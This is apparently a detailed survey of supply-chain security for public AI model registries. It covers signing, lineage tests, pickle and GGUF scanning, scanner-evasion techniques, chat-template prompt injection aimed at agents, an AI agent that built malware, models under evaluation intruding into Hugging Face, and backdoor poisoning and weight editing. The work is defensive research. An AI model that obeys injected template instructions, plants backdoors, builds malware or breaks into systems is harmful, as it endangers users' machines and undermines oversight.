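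If registries begin to reward signatures, large publishers may benefit most because they have security staff, their own domains and recognised names. A hobbyist would have to learn new tools only to show users an unfamiliar name, and someone with good reasons to use a pseudonym might not want to link a model to an email account. A registry that hid unsigned components would probably hide many more harmless hobby projects than malicious components.

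Automatic signing addresses the complaint that signing takes too much effort. If the registry signs at upload, a student's model gets the same kind of signature as a company's, at no cost. Experience with other software also suggests that a registry's choices strongly affect how many publishers sign and how well. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) compared Hugging Face with registries for Python, Java and container software. It found that requiring signatures increased their number, dedicated tools improved their quality, and publishers who started signing tended to continue.

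Automatic signing can show that version 5 came from the same account as the four versions a user already liked. Small publishers earn a reputation through this continuity, though a signature alone can't make an unknown publisher well known. Registries can give everyone this benefit by signing all uploads and allowing pseudonyms. They should not treat a signature as a mark of quality in search results, because an attacker can get one just as easily.

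### Whether a signature helps in five cases

Signatures work well against someone who alters a model file on a mirror, a site that redistributes copies. The altered file no longer matches the manifest, and the attacker can't make a new signature in the publisher's name. But the attacker can delete the signature and offer the model unsigned. Few users will find that strange as long as most models have no signature, so the protection depends on software that rejects unsigned files from publishers known to sign. A mirror could also offer an old, properly signed version with a known flaw, which would pass unless the user also checked the version.

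A breached registry is harder to deal with because the intruder may control the files, the badges and the download instructions. A signature still helps if the publisher made it with a key or identity outside the registry and the user checks it on their own machine. It helps less if the registry signs on the publisher's behalf, as in Kaggle's prototype, because an intruder who reached the signing service could produce valid signatures for altered files. The public log would preserve evidence of this, but somebody would have to notice it.

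In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was evaluating (OpenAI, 2026) broke into Hugging Face's production systems and obtained several service credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the intrusion had altered public models, datasets or Spaces (apps hosted on the site), but a user with neither an earlier copy nor a publisher's signature could not check this independently.

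An impersonator can produce a valid signature by signing under a name other than the real publisher's. Open-OSS could have signed its fake Privacy Filter, and the check would have confirmed that the files came from Open-OSS. Verification exposes the fraud only if the user checks the signature against OpenAI's identity and learned that identity from a source other than the fake model card. A plain "Signed" badge could make matters worse by making the fake look approved.

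The damage from a stolen publisher account depends on what the thief can reach. A thief can upload files but not sign them if the publisher keeps the signing key on a separate device, but if the registry signs every upload automatically, the thief's files receive genuine signatures. Trusted publishing leaves fewer long-lived tokens to steal, although a thief who takes over the GitHub repository can still run its approved workflow. The theft may also affect more than one model, since any member with write access to a Hugging Face organisation could change all its models, according to the 2023 study of the site. Hugging Face now offers resource groups, which can limit members to particular repositories.

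An honest publisher can also sign a model that has been compromised, for example by an attacker who planted examples in its training data. The signature will be valid and will lead users to trust a harmful model. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) notes that a skill's signed manifest likewise identifies the signer but does not guarantee that the skill behaves as the manifest claims. The format it proposes therefore records separately whether anyone has examined or tested the skill. A signature does help with the clean-up, because its hashes identify exactly which files users need to find and delete.

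### Testing claims of descent

Many models are modified versions of others, and users often trust them because of the original. Hugging Face lets publishers name the original themselves in a "base model" field, so they could falsely claim a famous one to attract users or leave out the real one to avoid its licence terms. If one company signs the original and a stranger signs a compressed copy, neither signature shows that the copy came from the original. Repeating the compression could show this, but none of the 198 repositories that Liu and Tsai examined recorded everything needed to repeat it.

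Researchers have therefore built tests for whether one model was derived from another. The test in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) compares two models' outputs on the same prompts and judges one model to be derived from the other if the outputs agree much more than those of unrelated models. It needs no access to the weights. On more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters, 90–95% of the derivations it identified were correct (precision), and it found 80–90% of all derivations (recall).

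These figures would not carry over directly to a registry. If a test detects 85% of derived models and wrongly links 5% of unrelated pairs, about 94% of its positive results are correct when half the pairs it examines are related, but only 47% are correct when one pair in 20 is related. Such a test is therefore much better suited to checking a publisher's stated base model than to searching a whole registry for undeclared relatives.

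A test can be more exact when it has access to the weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a neural network's internal units can be reordered without changing what the network does. The test compares one model with a second, and then with many shuffled versions of the second. If the two models began training separately, the original order should match no better than a shuffled one. The test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing such a close match by chance, so the user can choose how many false alarms to accept. It correctly identified every related pair among 210 pairs of public models.

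A dishonest publisher could defeat this test by shuffling the units before uploading. The paper's second test withstands such changes but lacks the first test's exact guarantee about false alarms.

Even a perfect test of whether one model was derived from another would not show whether the derived model contains a backdoor. An attacker can train a backdoor into a respected model and truthfully name the original as the base, and the altered model would correctly pass the test.

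## Scanning model files for hidden code

Some model files contain code as well as weights, and opening one can run that code. Scanners look for harmful code before anyone opens the file. Signatures and lineage tests help establish where a model came from, but not whether opening its file will run code.

### Why a model file can be a program

Saving a model turns objects in memory into bytes, and loading it rebuilds the objects from those bytes. Some file formats store only data in a fixed layout, but pickle stores instructions for rebuilding the objects, so it can save almost any Python object. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, pickle is the default format for model weights in PyTorch, a widely used library for building and running models.

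Python opens a pickle by carrying out its instructions in order. It keeps intermediate results on a stack, a pile from which instructions take values and to which they add new ones. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, identify three kinds of instruction that matter for security:

- Import instructions fetch a function or class from the Python code on the user's machine.
- Invocation instructions call what the file has imported, using arguments that the file supplies.
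- Alteration instructions change an object that already exists, for example by adding an entry to a list.

A stop instruction ends the process, and the object on top of the stack becomes the loaded model.

A harmless file might import the function that rebuilds one layer of the network and call it with that layer's settings, while a malicious file can import a function that runs operating-system commands and pass it the attacker's command. Both files follow the format's rules. The command runs during loading, and the remaining instructions can still produce a working model, so the user may notice nothing. These dangers have been publicly known since 2011, according to *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025).

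Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* mentions Keras, another model-building library, whose "Lambda" layers can run arbitrary code, as pickle files can.

### Safetensors, GGUF and custom code

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a safer alternative to Python's pickle format. A safetensors file holds tensors (blocks of numbers) and simple metadata, and the format has no instruction for calling a function.

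GGUF, the format for running models locally, followed in August 2023. A GGUF file contains a header, metadata, a table of tensor positions, and the weights, in that order. The metadata usually includes a chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation into the exact text the model reads. Programs such as llama.cpp run the template in a restricted environment with no access to Python, so it can't simply start a command on the user's machine, but it can add text that the user doesn't see in the chat window, including instructions to the model.

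A repository's config.json file can direct the loading library to custom Python files, whatever format the weights use. Leaving trust_remote_code off should stop those files from running, but Underhill (2026), in *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution*, reports a flaw in the transformers library that let a malicious model run code anyway. The protection also depends on keeping the library up to date.

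| What the user loads | What happens | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle file | Python carries out the file's instructions | The instructions can call harmful functions |
| Safetensors file | The loader reads numbers and metadata | The numbers may produce harmful behaviour later |
| GGUF file | The loader reads numbers and metadata, and the template shapes each prompt | The template can add hidden instructions |
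| Custom Python files | Python runs them if the user allows it | They can do anything the user's other programs can do |

### How many popular models still use pickle

Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 that had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle files in 929 (9.3%). Large organisations including OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM still publish such files, and the most popular one had 7.2 million monthly downloads.

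Kellas and colleagues had found a much higher share, 44.9%, in March 2025. But they counted popular repositories of any age, while Qin and colleagues counted only those created in the previous year. The difference suggests that publishers of new models have largely moved away from pickle, but it does not mean that four-fifths of the old pickle files have gone. The share among all popular models today is probably between the two figures.

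Old models matter because people keep downloading them. In March 2025, repositories containing pickle files received about 2.1 billion downloads a month. Most of those downloads went to repositories that also offered safetensors, so many users may never have opened the pickle version. Repositories with only pickle models still accounted for more than 400 million of these monthly downloads.

### What Hugging Face scans and what users see

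Hugging Face runs ClamAV, a free antivirus program, on every file each time somebody commits a change. Antivirus programs traditionally search for known malware, but Cisco says ClamAV can now also detect dangerous instructions in common model formats. Hugging Face's own tool, picklescan, lists the functions and classes that a pickle file imports and marks the suspicious ones.

Three outside companies add their scan results to Hugging Face. Protect AI has scanned models on the site with its Guardian product since October 2024, according to its *4M Models Scanned*. JFrog's scanner detects code in model files and also analyses what it would do, since such code is often harmless. VirusTotal, which collects results from many antivirus programs, announced in October 2025 that its results would also appear on Hugging Face's file pages (VirusTotal, 2025). Hugging Face looks up each file's hash in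 VirusTotal's database, so a new file has no results until somebody submits it to VirusTotal. When HiddenLayer examined repositories connected with an intrusion by AI agents, it found that Hugging Face had submitted at least some files itself.

A repository's file list shows a badge beside each scanned file. In nono31's *malicious-models-repo*, a collection of deliberately malicious samples, a banner shows that six files were "scanned as unsafe", and the entry for one pickle file names the operating-system function it imports. The files were still listed about a month after their upload. A missing badge is not a sign of safety, because the scan may not have started, may still be running or may have failed.

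The warning does not block downloads. One repository with a file labelled "unsafe" had about 600,000 downloads a month when Qin and colleagues collected their data. People who load models from a script may also never see the warning, because it appears on the website.

The labels are hard to act on. Of the 8,859 popular pickle files for which Qin and colleagues found a Hugging Face result, 5,840 were labelled "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files and found nothing malicious. Most were image-recognition models that used a standard Python function for looking up part of an object, which attackers can also use. The "unsafe" label may still be right for other files, because malicious files are probably rarer in popular repositories than elsewhere.

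### Blocklists and allowlists

A blocklist names functions known to be dangerous, and the scanner flags any file that imports one. This works well against crude attacks, and a short list usually doesn't flag harmless models. But according to Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), an effective blocklist would have to cover nearly every Python library, which is impossible in practice. ReversingLabs reports that researchers at Checkmarx, another security company, found functions that could run code but were missing from picklescan's list.

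In tests by Kellas and colleagues, ModelScan, Protect AI's free blocklist scanner, missed nine malicious models. Five used functions that weren't on the blocklist, and a longer list would help only with these. Three fetched more code while running, so the harmful part was not in the instructions the scanner had examined. ModelScan stopped reading the ninth too early.

An allowlist instead permits only functions that somebody has judged safe. A scanner can use it to raise warnings, and a loader can use it to refuse a file. PyTorch's weights-only loader, the default since version 2.6, refuses files that use functions outside its list. This stops unfamiliar malicious functions as reliably as well-known ones, but it also blocks legitimate models that need unlisted functions.

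Such models are fairly common. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models, and 219 of them (15.4%) had at least one model that the weights-only loader rejected. These repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Users can add functions to the list, but they then have to decide which ones are safe. Some libraries switch the protection off instead. Flair, a text-analysis library, does this so that its own models will load. Hugging Face's scanner warns about one popular Flair model. Kellas and colleagues had to read both the model's instructions and the library's source code to establish that it was harmless.

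PickleBall builds a separate allowlist for each library. It starts from the library's source code and the expected class, or object type, of the finished model. It then identifies the other types that object can contain and the functions Python needs to restore them. This produces a list of what a file may import and a shorter list of functions it may call. A replacement for Python's pickle loader enforces both.

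If a file imports something outside the lists, PickleBall replaces it with an inert placeholder and raises an error only if the program tries to use the placeholder. This allows a harmless model to load even if it contains, for example, leftover training settings.

In tests, PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 201 of 252 harmless ones (79.8%). PyTorch's weights-only loader also blocked every malicious model but loaded only 157 of the harmless ones (62.3%). PickleBall's improvement over the weights-only loader varied between libraries. It loaded 17 of 18 flair models, but only 15 of 51 models made with a recent version of YOLO, a popular family of image-recognition models. The weights-only loader loaded none from either group.

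Ordinary users cannot yet rely on PickleBall for every model. Kellas and colleagues had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries before it could analyse them. An attacker might also combine permitted functions in a harmful way, although the researchers knew of no such attack.

### When the scanner and the loader read a file differently

Even a perfect list is useless if the scanner misses the instructions that the loader will run. A PyTorch file is usually an archive with a pickle inside, so the scanner has to open the archive, find the pickle and interpret its instructions exactly as PyTorch would. If the scanner stops reading at a point where PyTorch continues, a dangerous file can pass without an alert.

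In February 2025, ReversingLabs documented this problem in two malicious models and named the evasion technique nullifAI. *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (Help Net Security, 2025) explains that the models used an unusual archive format and contained deliberately broken pickles. Python executes a pickle's instructions in order, so the malicious part ran before Python reached the broken part. Picklescan reported an error at the broken part but not the dangerous functions before it.

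The code opened a connection that gave an outsider control of the machine. Screenshots of the repositories suggest that the models had been online for more than eight months. The models looked like a test of a new method rather than a broad campaign, since they did not imitate a well-known model. Hugging Face removed them and improved picklescan's handling of broken files.

Other ways to evade scanners remained after the repair. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) tested picklescan, ModelScan and two scanning services used by Hugging Face. The researchers built nine files that exploited errors in how scanners open models, and seven got past every scanner. They also built attacks from a range of risky functions, and the best scanner, Protect AI's online service, missed 89% of those attacks. Because the attacks were designed to evade scanners, this figure shows what a determined attacker could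 achieve at the time, not how often the service misses ordinary malware.

Someone appears to have used this research in an attack. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* describes a model uploaded on 27 March 2026 in an older archive format that PyTorch could open but Hugging Face's scanners could not. The malicious command was in plain text, yet none of the scanners flagged it. A researcher reported the model three days later, and it is no longer on the site.

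Qin and colleagues then found a weakness in how scanners interpret a pickle's instructions. A pickle can refer to a function by a number, which Python looks up in a table. Earlier instructions in the same file can change that table, so a scanner that doesn't track the change can't determine which function will run. ModelScan flagged neither of the researchers' two test files. Picklescan flagged both, but only because it did not recognise one of the imports.

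Pickle implementations may differ in which files they accept as valid. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) looks for such differences by running automatically generated files through several implementations.

Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, can avoid many of these mismatches by letting PyTorch open the archive and then intercepting the pickle before any instruction runs. A simpler precaution is to treat a failed scan as a warning. Of the 9,544 pickle files in Qin and colleagues' survey of popular repositories, 685 (about 7%) had no valid Hugging Face result. They found nothing malicious in those files, but a user can't tell from a missing result whether a file is harmless or built to defeat the scanner.

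### Measured detection rates and false positives

Qin and colleagues compared four scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious pickle models. They built one of the scanners, DITTO, so its results are self-reported.

| Scanner | Method | Files it could scan | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Blocklist | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| Picklescan | Both kinds of list | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
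| Fickling | Allowlist | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | Analysis of how functions are used | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns leave out files that a scanner could not read. This understates picklescan's miss rate, because the tool failed to open seven malicious files in the test set. Counting those files as misses raises the rate from zero to at least 7.6%.

With its default settings, Fickling, the scanner from Trail of Bits, uses an allowlist that is too narrow. It permits only a few basic Python functions, while nearly every real model also needs functions from a machine-learning library. Fickling therefore flags 99.5% of harmless files, so its warnings are almost no help in identifying malicious ones.

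DITTO is designed to identify what a function is doing in a particular file. It simulates the pickle's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, and records how each suspicious import is used. It then discards the routine steps and passes the rest to a language model, which assesses whether they look like normal loading or an attack. If all 9,544 popular pickle files in the survey were harmless, DITTO would raise about 67 false alarms, based on its false-positive rate. Picklescan would raise about 2,700, too many for anyone to investigate carefully.

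This approach has its own weaknesses. DITTO takes about four seconds per model, compared with a fraction of a second for the others. Its accuracy also depends on the language model it uses. With GPT-4.1 nano, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that did no real damage, but it made no mistakes with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. An attacker could also put text in the file to make the language model classify the code as safe. DITTO resisted one such attempt in a preliminary test, which is too little evidence to show whether it would resist others.

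Kellas and colleagues obtained similar results for ModelScan, which missed 10.7% of malicious models and flagged 6.3% of harmless ones. But about a third of the models in Qin and colleagues' comparison came from the PickleBall dataset, so neither study independently confirms the other. Kellas and colleagues also tested ModelTracer, which runs a model and monitors what it does. It raised no false alarms but missed 47.6% of the malicious models, in part because it did not treat reading or writing files as suspicious.

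All these detection rates may be too optimistic. Of the 84 malicious models that Kellas and colleagues used, 82 were known because earlier scanners had found them. Malicious models that no scanner has caught can't appear in such a collection.

Companies' own figures are harder to interpret. Protect AI scanned more than four million models and counted about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them, according to The Next Web (2026). That is about 1.3% of the models, but "suspicious" covers far more than malware, and the total doesn't show how many alerts were false positives. JFrog says it designed its scanner to reduce false positives, but none of the three studies that measured error rates tested it.

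### Hidden instructions in GGUF files

Pickle scanners look for dangerous Python instructions, so they have little to find in a GGUF file. Pillar Security warned in July 2025 that attackers could hide instructions in the file's chat template. By November 2026, at least two people or groups were hiding instructions this way on Hugging Face.

On 26 November the security site malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that five malicious GGUF models from two accounts had been downloaded 2,428 times by the following day. *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (黃) reports that downloads had reached 2,807 when Hugging Face took the models down on 29 November.

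An account called Mir2k published two of the models, which accounted for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads. Each file had a Windows program attached after the weights. GGUF loaders read only the parts of the file that the header and tensor table point to, so they ignored the extra data and the models worked normally. The chat templates were harmless until 26 November, four days after the attacker created the repositories, when the attacker changed the templates so that each model began every answer with a command. If a user copied the command into PowerShell, the Windows command line, and ran it, it would extract and start the hidden program. The program could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and give the attacker control of the computer.

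The other three models, from the account timdedid, had no program attached. When a user's message contained a common phrase, their template added a false system instruction that directed any agent with access to PowerShell to download and run a script. A person who only chatted with the model was in little danger, but an agent with permission to run commands could infect the machine without the user copying anything.

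Neither antivirus programs nor pickle scanners flagged the files, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). The attached program should have been easier to catch, since a scanner can calculate from the header and tensor table where the weights end and flag any data after that point. Düzgün has released a free tool that does this and can rebuild a clean file with the same weights. Templates are harder to check because they normally add text to a conversation, so detecting a malicious one requires interpreting that text.

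The word "victims" in Düzgün's title is an overstatement. As Düzgün notes, Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November received a template without the trap, and later users could be infected only if they copied and ran the command themselves. The number of infected computers is unknown.

Five models in more than three million is a tiny share, but the true number may be higher. The scan examined 572,184 chat templates and could find only the kinds of tampering that Düzgün knew to look for.

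### A model with no weights

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a different attack, which JFrog found two days before malspark's scan. A new account had published a repository that it presented as a version of Meta's Llama 3.2, but which contained a program for stealing passwords and access keys. The repository's configuration file directed the loading library to malicious Python files, and the attacker had put the same code in two pickle files as a second way to run it.

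JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the repository. The agent was running ARTEX, a system for carrying out cyberattacks, on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent loaded the model on its own machine, and the malicious code sent the agent's OpenAI key and database password to a Hugging Face repository, where JFrog found them. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

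About five hours later, the same account published a second model under a new name. It contained no weights, only custom Python code and the files needed to load it. Hugging Face displayed no warning. The model had no pickle file to scan, and the antivirus scan did not flag the Python files. A user who enabled trust_remote_code would have run the malicious code before the library looked for any weights.

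Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims. The speed of the attempt is still worrying, because an agent that can upload a model, see whether the site flags it and try again within hours can search for gaps in a scanner much faster than most human attackers.

A simple check for missing weights would have helped here, because a repository that claims to hold a language model but has no weights is suspicious, whatever its Python files contain. Registries could also scan custom code as carefully as they scan pickles, although legitimate code, like malicious code, often downloads files and reads settings. Users can read the Python files before enabling trust_remote_code and pin the commit they have read.

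### What safetensors solves

A safetensors file can't call any functions, so nobody has to decide which ones are dangerous. Its loader also rejects a file unless the tensors fill the data section exactly, so the Mir2k method of attaching a program after the weights would not work. Independent security audits have examined the format. For a user who needs only the weights, choosing safetensors is more reliable than trusting any of the pickle scanners above.

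A registry could go further and refuse new pickle files. This would protect users who ignore warnings, but it would exclude models that store more than weights, such as the YOLO models that PyTorch's restricted loader rejects. Their makers would have to separate the weights from the code that rebuilds the rest of the model. If they then published that code as custom Python files, users would face much the same risk, though the code would be easier to read.

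Publishers also add pickle files to models that were first released in a safer format. Kellas and colleagues found modified versions of Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 that included a pickle file of training settings, although the original developers had released the weights as safetensors. Other publishers keep an old pickle copy beside the newer safetensors file. A repository with a safetensors file may therefore still contain other files that are unsafe to open.

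Chat templates remain a risk with safetensors. Models in this format usually keep the template in a separate text file, where it can add hidden instructions just as it can in GGUF. The format also preserves the weights exactly, including any backdoor trained into them.

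## Why model weights cannot be reviewed like source code

A backdoor in model weights consists of ordinary numbers in an ordinary file, so scanners for hidden code can't find it. A reviewer can check a suspicious program by reading its source code, comparing it with an earlier version, or rebuilding it and confirming that the result matches, but all three methods work much less well for a model.

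### Reading, comparing and rebuilding

Reading every number in a model with 7 billion weights, at one per second without stopping, would take about 220 years. Reading faster would not help, because a weight has no meaning by itself. Its effect depends on billions of other weights and on the text the model is processing. By contrast, a line of code that opens a network connection does the same thing on every run, and a reviewer can ask why the program needs it.

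Software can list the differences between two versions of a program or a model. A change to a program may be only a few lines long. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, can shift almost every weight, so the list may be as long as the model itself. The size of a change is also a poor guide to whether it is harmful. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted working backdoors by editing only six or seven neurons, the small units that a model's weights connect.

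If a program's build is reproducible, anyone can compile the source code and compare the result with the published file, which exposes a publisher who shows clean source code but distributes a program made from something else. The equivalent for a model would be to train it again, but developers rarely publish their training data, and training a large model can cost millions of dollars. A second run also seldom produces identical weights, because training spreads the arithmetic over many processors and tiny rounding differences between runs add up.

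Fully open models, whose developers publish the data and training code as well as the weights, make some of this possible. EleutherAI's Pythia models also come with copies saved during training and the training program's internal state at each save. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used these in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* to resume training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from its halfway point. An auditor could replay a short stretch of training this way and compare the result with the next saved copy, using a fraction of the computing needed for a full run. An auditor could also search the training data for a reported trigger. Finding an unknown trigger is much harder, because a few hundred documents among hundreds of billions of words can be enough to plant one.

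### How a backdoor gets into the weights

Anyone who trains a model can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, which means including examples that pair a trigger with the unwanted behaviour. Someone other than the publisher can also do this, because large models learn from text collected from the public web, where anyone can post a document that a developer might collect.

Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a model. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained a trigger followed by gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 were not enough.

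In these experiments, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage, which would make large models harder to poison. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The same pattern held when Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on poisoned data, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

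Gibberish is a mild harm, however, and a more complex behaviour may need more examples. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted this early survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. Backdoors added during fine-tuning can be more durable. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites earlier work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove such backdoors.

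An attacker who has the weights can also edit them directly, without any training data. *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026) reports that an inexpensive language model did this by itself in 16.5 minutes for $1.74, and that one edit changed only 6,144 of a model's 1.24 billion numbers. Zeng and colleagues say that Claude Code discovered the idea behind their attack in February 2026. On Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an NVIDIA model for agents, the edited model predicted the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of test sessions containing the trigger and in none of the others. The attack was less reliable on the larger Qwen3.6-27B, at 51% to 84% depending on how many examples the researchers used. These rates come from recorded sessions, so they don't measure how often an agent running freely would carry out the command.

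At these costs, an attacker doesn't need a large budget or much expertise to plant a backdoor. It is harder for a registry to check for one, and in some cases it may be impossible.

### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) illustrates the problem with a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can alter a few unimportant digits in any application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, and the model will approve the loan.

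The formal definition compares two ways of producing a model that answers +1 or −1:

- Honest training produces a classifier h.
- Dishonest training produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key k. For an input x, the attacker can use k to compute a very similar input x′ for which h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish h̃ from h noticeably better than guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

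The paper proves two main results. One covers testers who can only give the model inputs and see its answers. It holds for any classifier, assuming secure digital signatures exist. The attacker adds a mechanism that changes the answer when the input contains a hidden valid signature. Nobody can forge a signature without the key, so no tester can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original disagree. But a person who downloads the weights can examine the model itself and might notice the mechanism.

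The other result covers testers who have the weights and the training data, as a registry might. It is much narrower, applying only to two simple kinds of model, one built on random Fourier features (a fixed random transformation of the input) and one with a single hidden layer of random units. Training for both starts from random numbers, which the attacker replaces with numbers that look random but contain a hidden pattern. The proofs assume that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems. For the random-feature model, the problem involves lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the other model, it is sparse PCA, the task of finding a faint pattern that affects only a few of many noisy measurements.

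This second result also weakens the case for rebuilding. The backdoor remains undetectable even if the attacker publishes the random numbers used in training, so a reviewer could repeat the training exactly and get the same backdoored weights. To rule this out, the reviewer would have to supply the random numbers or verify that the developer had chosen them fairly.

Today's language models have dozens of layers, all changed by training, so the proof for testers with the weights does not cover them. Later papers have extended it in three directions:

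- *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models, but only if training ends with a cryptographic step that scrambles how the model works. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, call such constructions far from practical and note that the honest models would need the same step.
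- Bogdanov and colleagues themselves cover deep networks whose first layer is a fixed set of random numbers. Their backdoor makes very different inputs produce almost the same output, which could fool a system that recognises images but would not make an agent run a command.
- Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, cover image classifiers that somebody has already trained. Their attack lowers accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the proof compares the altered model with a copy of the original that has random noise added to it.

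None of these papers proves that an attacker could hide a backdoor perfectly in an ordinary language model, and no one has proved that a test could find every backdoor in one.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned examples can't plant a backdoor whose triggers are too hard for a defender to learn to recognise. The training process itself has to learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs, so a defender with equally many labelled examples could learn it by running the same process. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this. But the defender needs inputs that set off the backdoor, which reviewers don't have for a newly uploaded model from a stranger. The result also doesn't cover backdoors made by editing the weights directly.

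### What testing a model's behaviour can show

Reviewers can instead run the model many times and see whether it misbehaves. If it fails a randomly chosen test with probability p, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a p of roughly 3/n. After 10,000 tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%.

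Test results are useful evidence about ordinary mistakes, but they apply only to inputs like those tested. An attacker chooses a trigger that ordinary inputs don't contain and then supplies it deliberately, so a model that fails once in a trillion random tests may still fail every time the attacker uses the trigger.

Guessing the trigger is impractical if it is even moderately long. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, possible three-token triggers. A tester who added three random tokens to each of a million prompts would have about a 1 in 125 million chance of finding the trigger. At a thousand tests a second, the tester would need about 2,700 years to have an even chance of finding it.

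Standard benchmarks also reveal little. Zeng and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-27B and two backdoored versions of it on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. The original solved 65.8% of the problems on a single attempt, and the backdoored versions solved 65.4% and 65.8%. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the original completed 41 of 88 tasks and each backdoored version completed 37. A gap of four tasks could be chance, and a user who has only a backdoored version has nothing to compare it with.

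A trigger can be a topic, a person or a style of writing rather than a fixed string. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) also mentions triggers made of short strings scattered through a conversation. Even a complete search of the vocabulary would miss these triggers.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Better methods look for signs that narrow the search. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reviews TrojAI, a multi-year US intelligence research programme that held competitions to detect backdoors. Working backwards to find the trigger was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. Statistical analysis of the weights was faster but became much less effective on large models. The programme's final report still describes large language models as an unsolved problem.

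Microsoft's 2026 scanner takes advantage of the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings, and some of the outputs often contain poisoned training examples.
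2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It adds candidate strings to ordinary prompts and measures three signs of a trigger. The model processes the string largely apart from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from its usual answer.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on more prompts and flags the model if one of them changes its behaviour enough.

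The scanner does not need the exact trigger, because partial versions often activate the backdoor. In one family of very small models, a single token from the trigger activated it about half the time.

The tests covered models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and it flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 21% (at 95% confidence). The scanner also found the backdoor in five of six models trained to write insecure code after a trigger.

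The method requires no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour, but its last step used one score designed for fixed sentences and another for insecure code. Other kinds of harm would need further scores. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always leads to the same response and recommends using it alongside other defences.

The scanner also depends on poisoned examples appearing in the model's output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and even that text would not have activated it. The test covered only a simplified version of the scanner's first step, but it suggests that triggers based on meaning are harder to extract than fixed strings.

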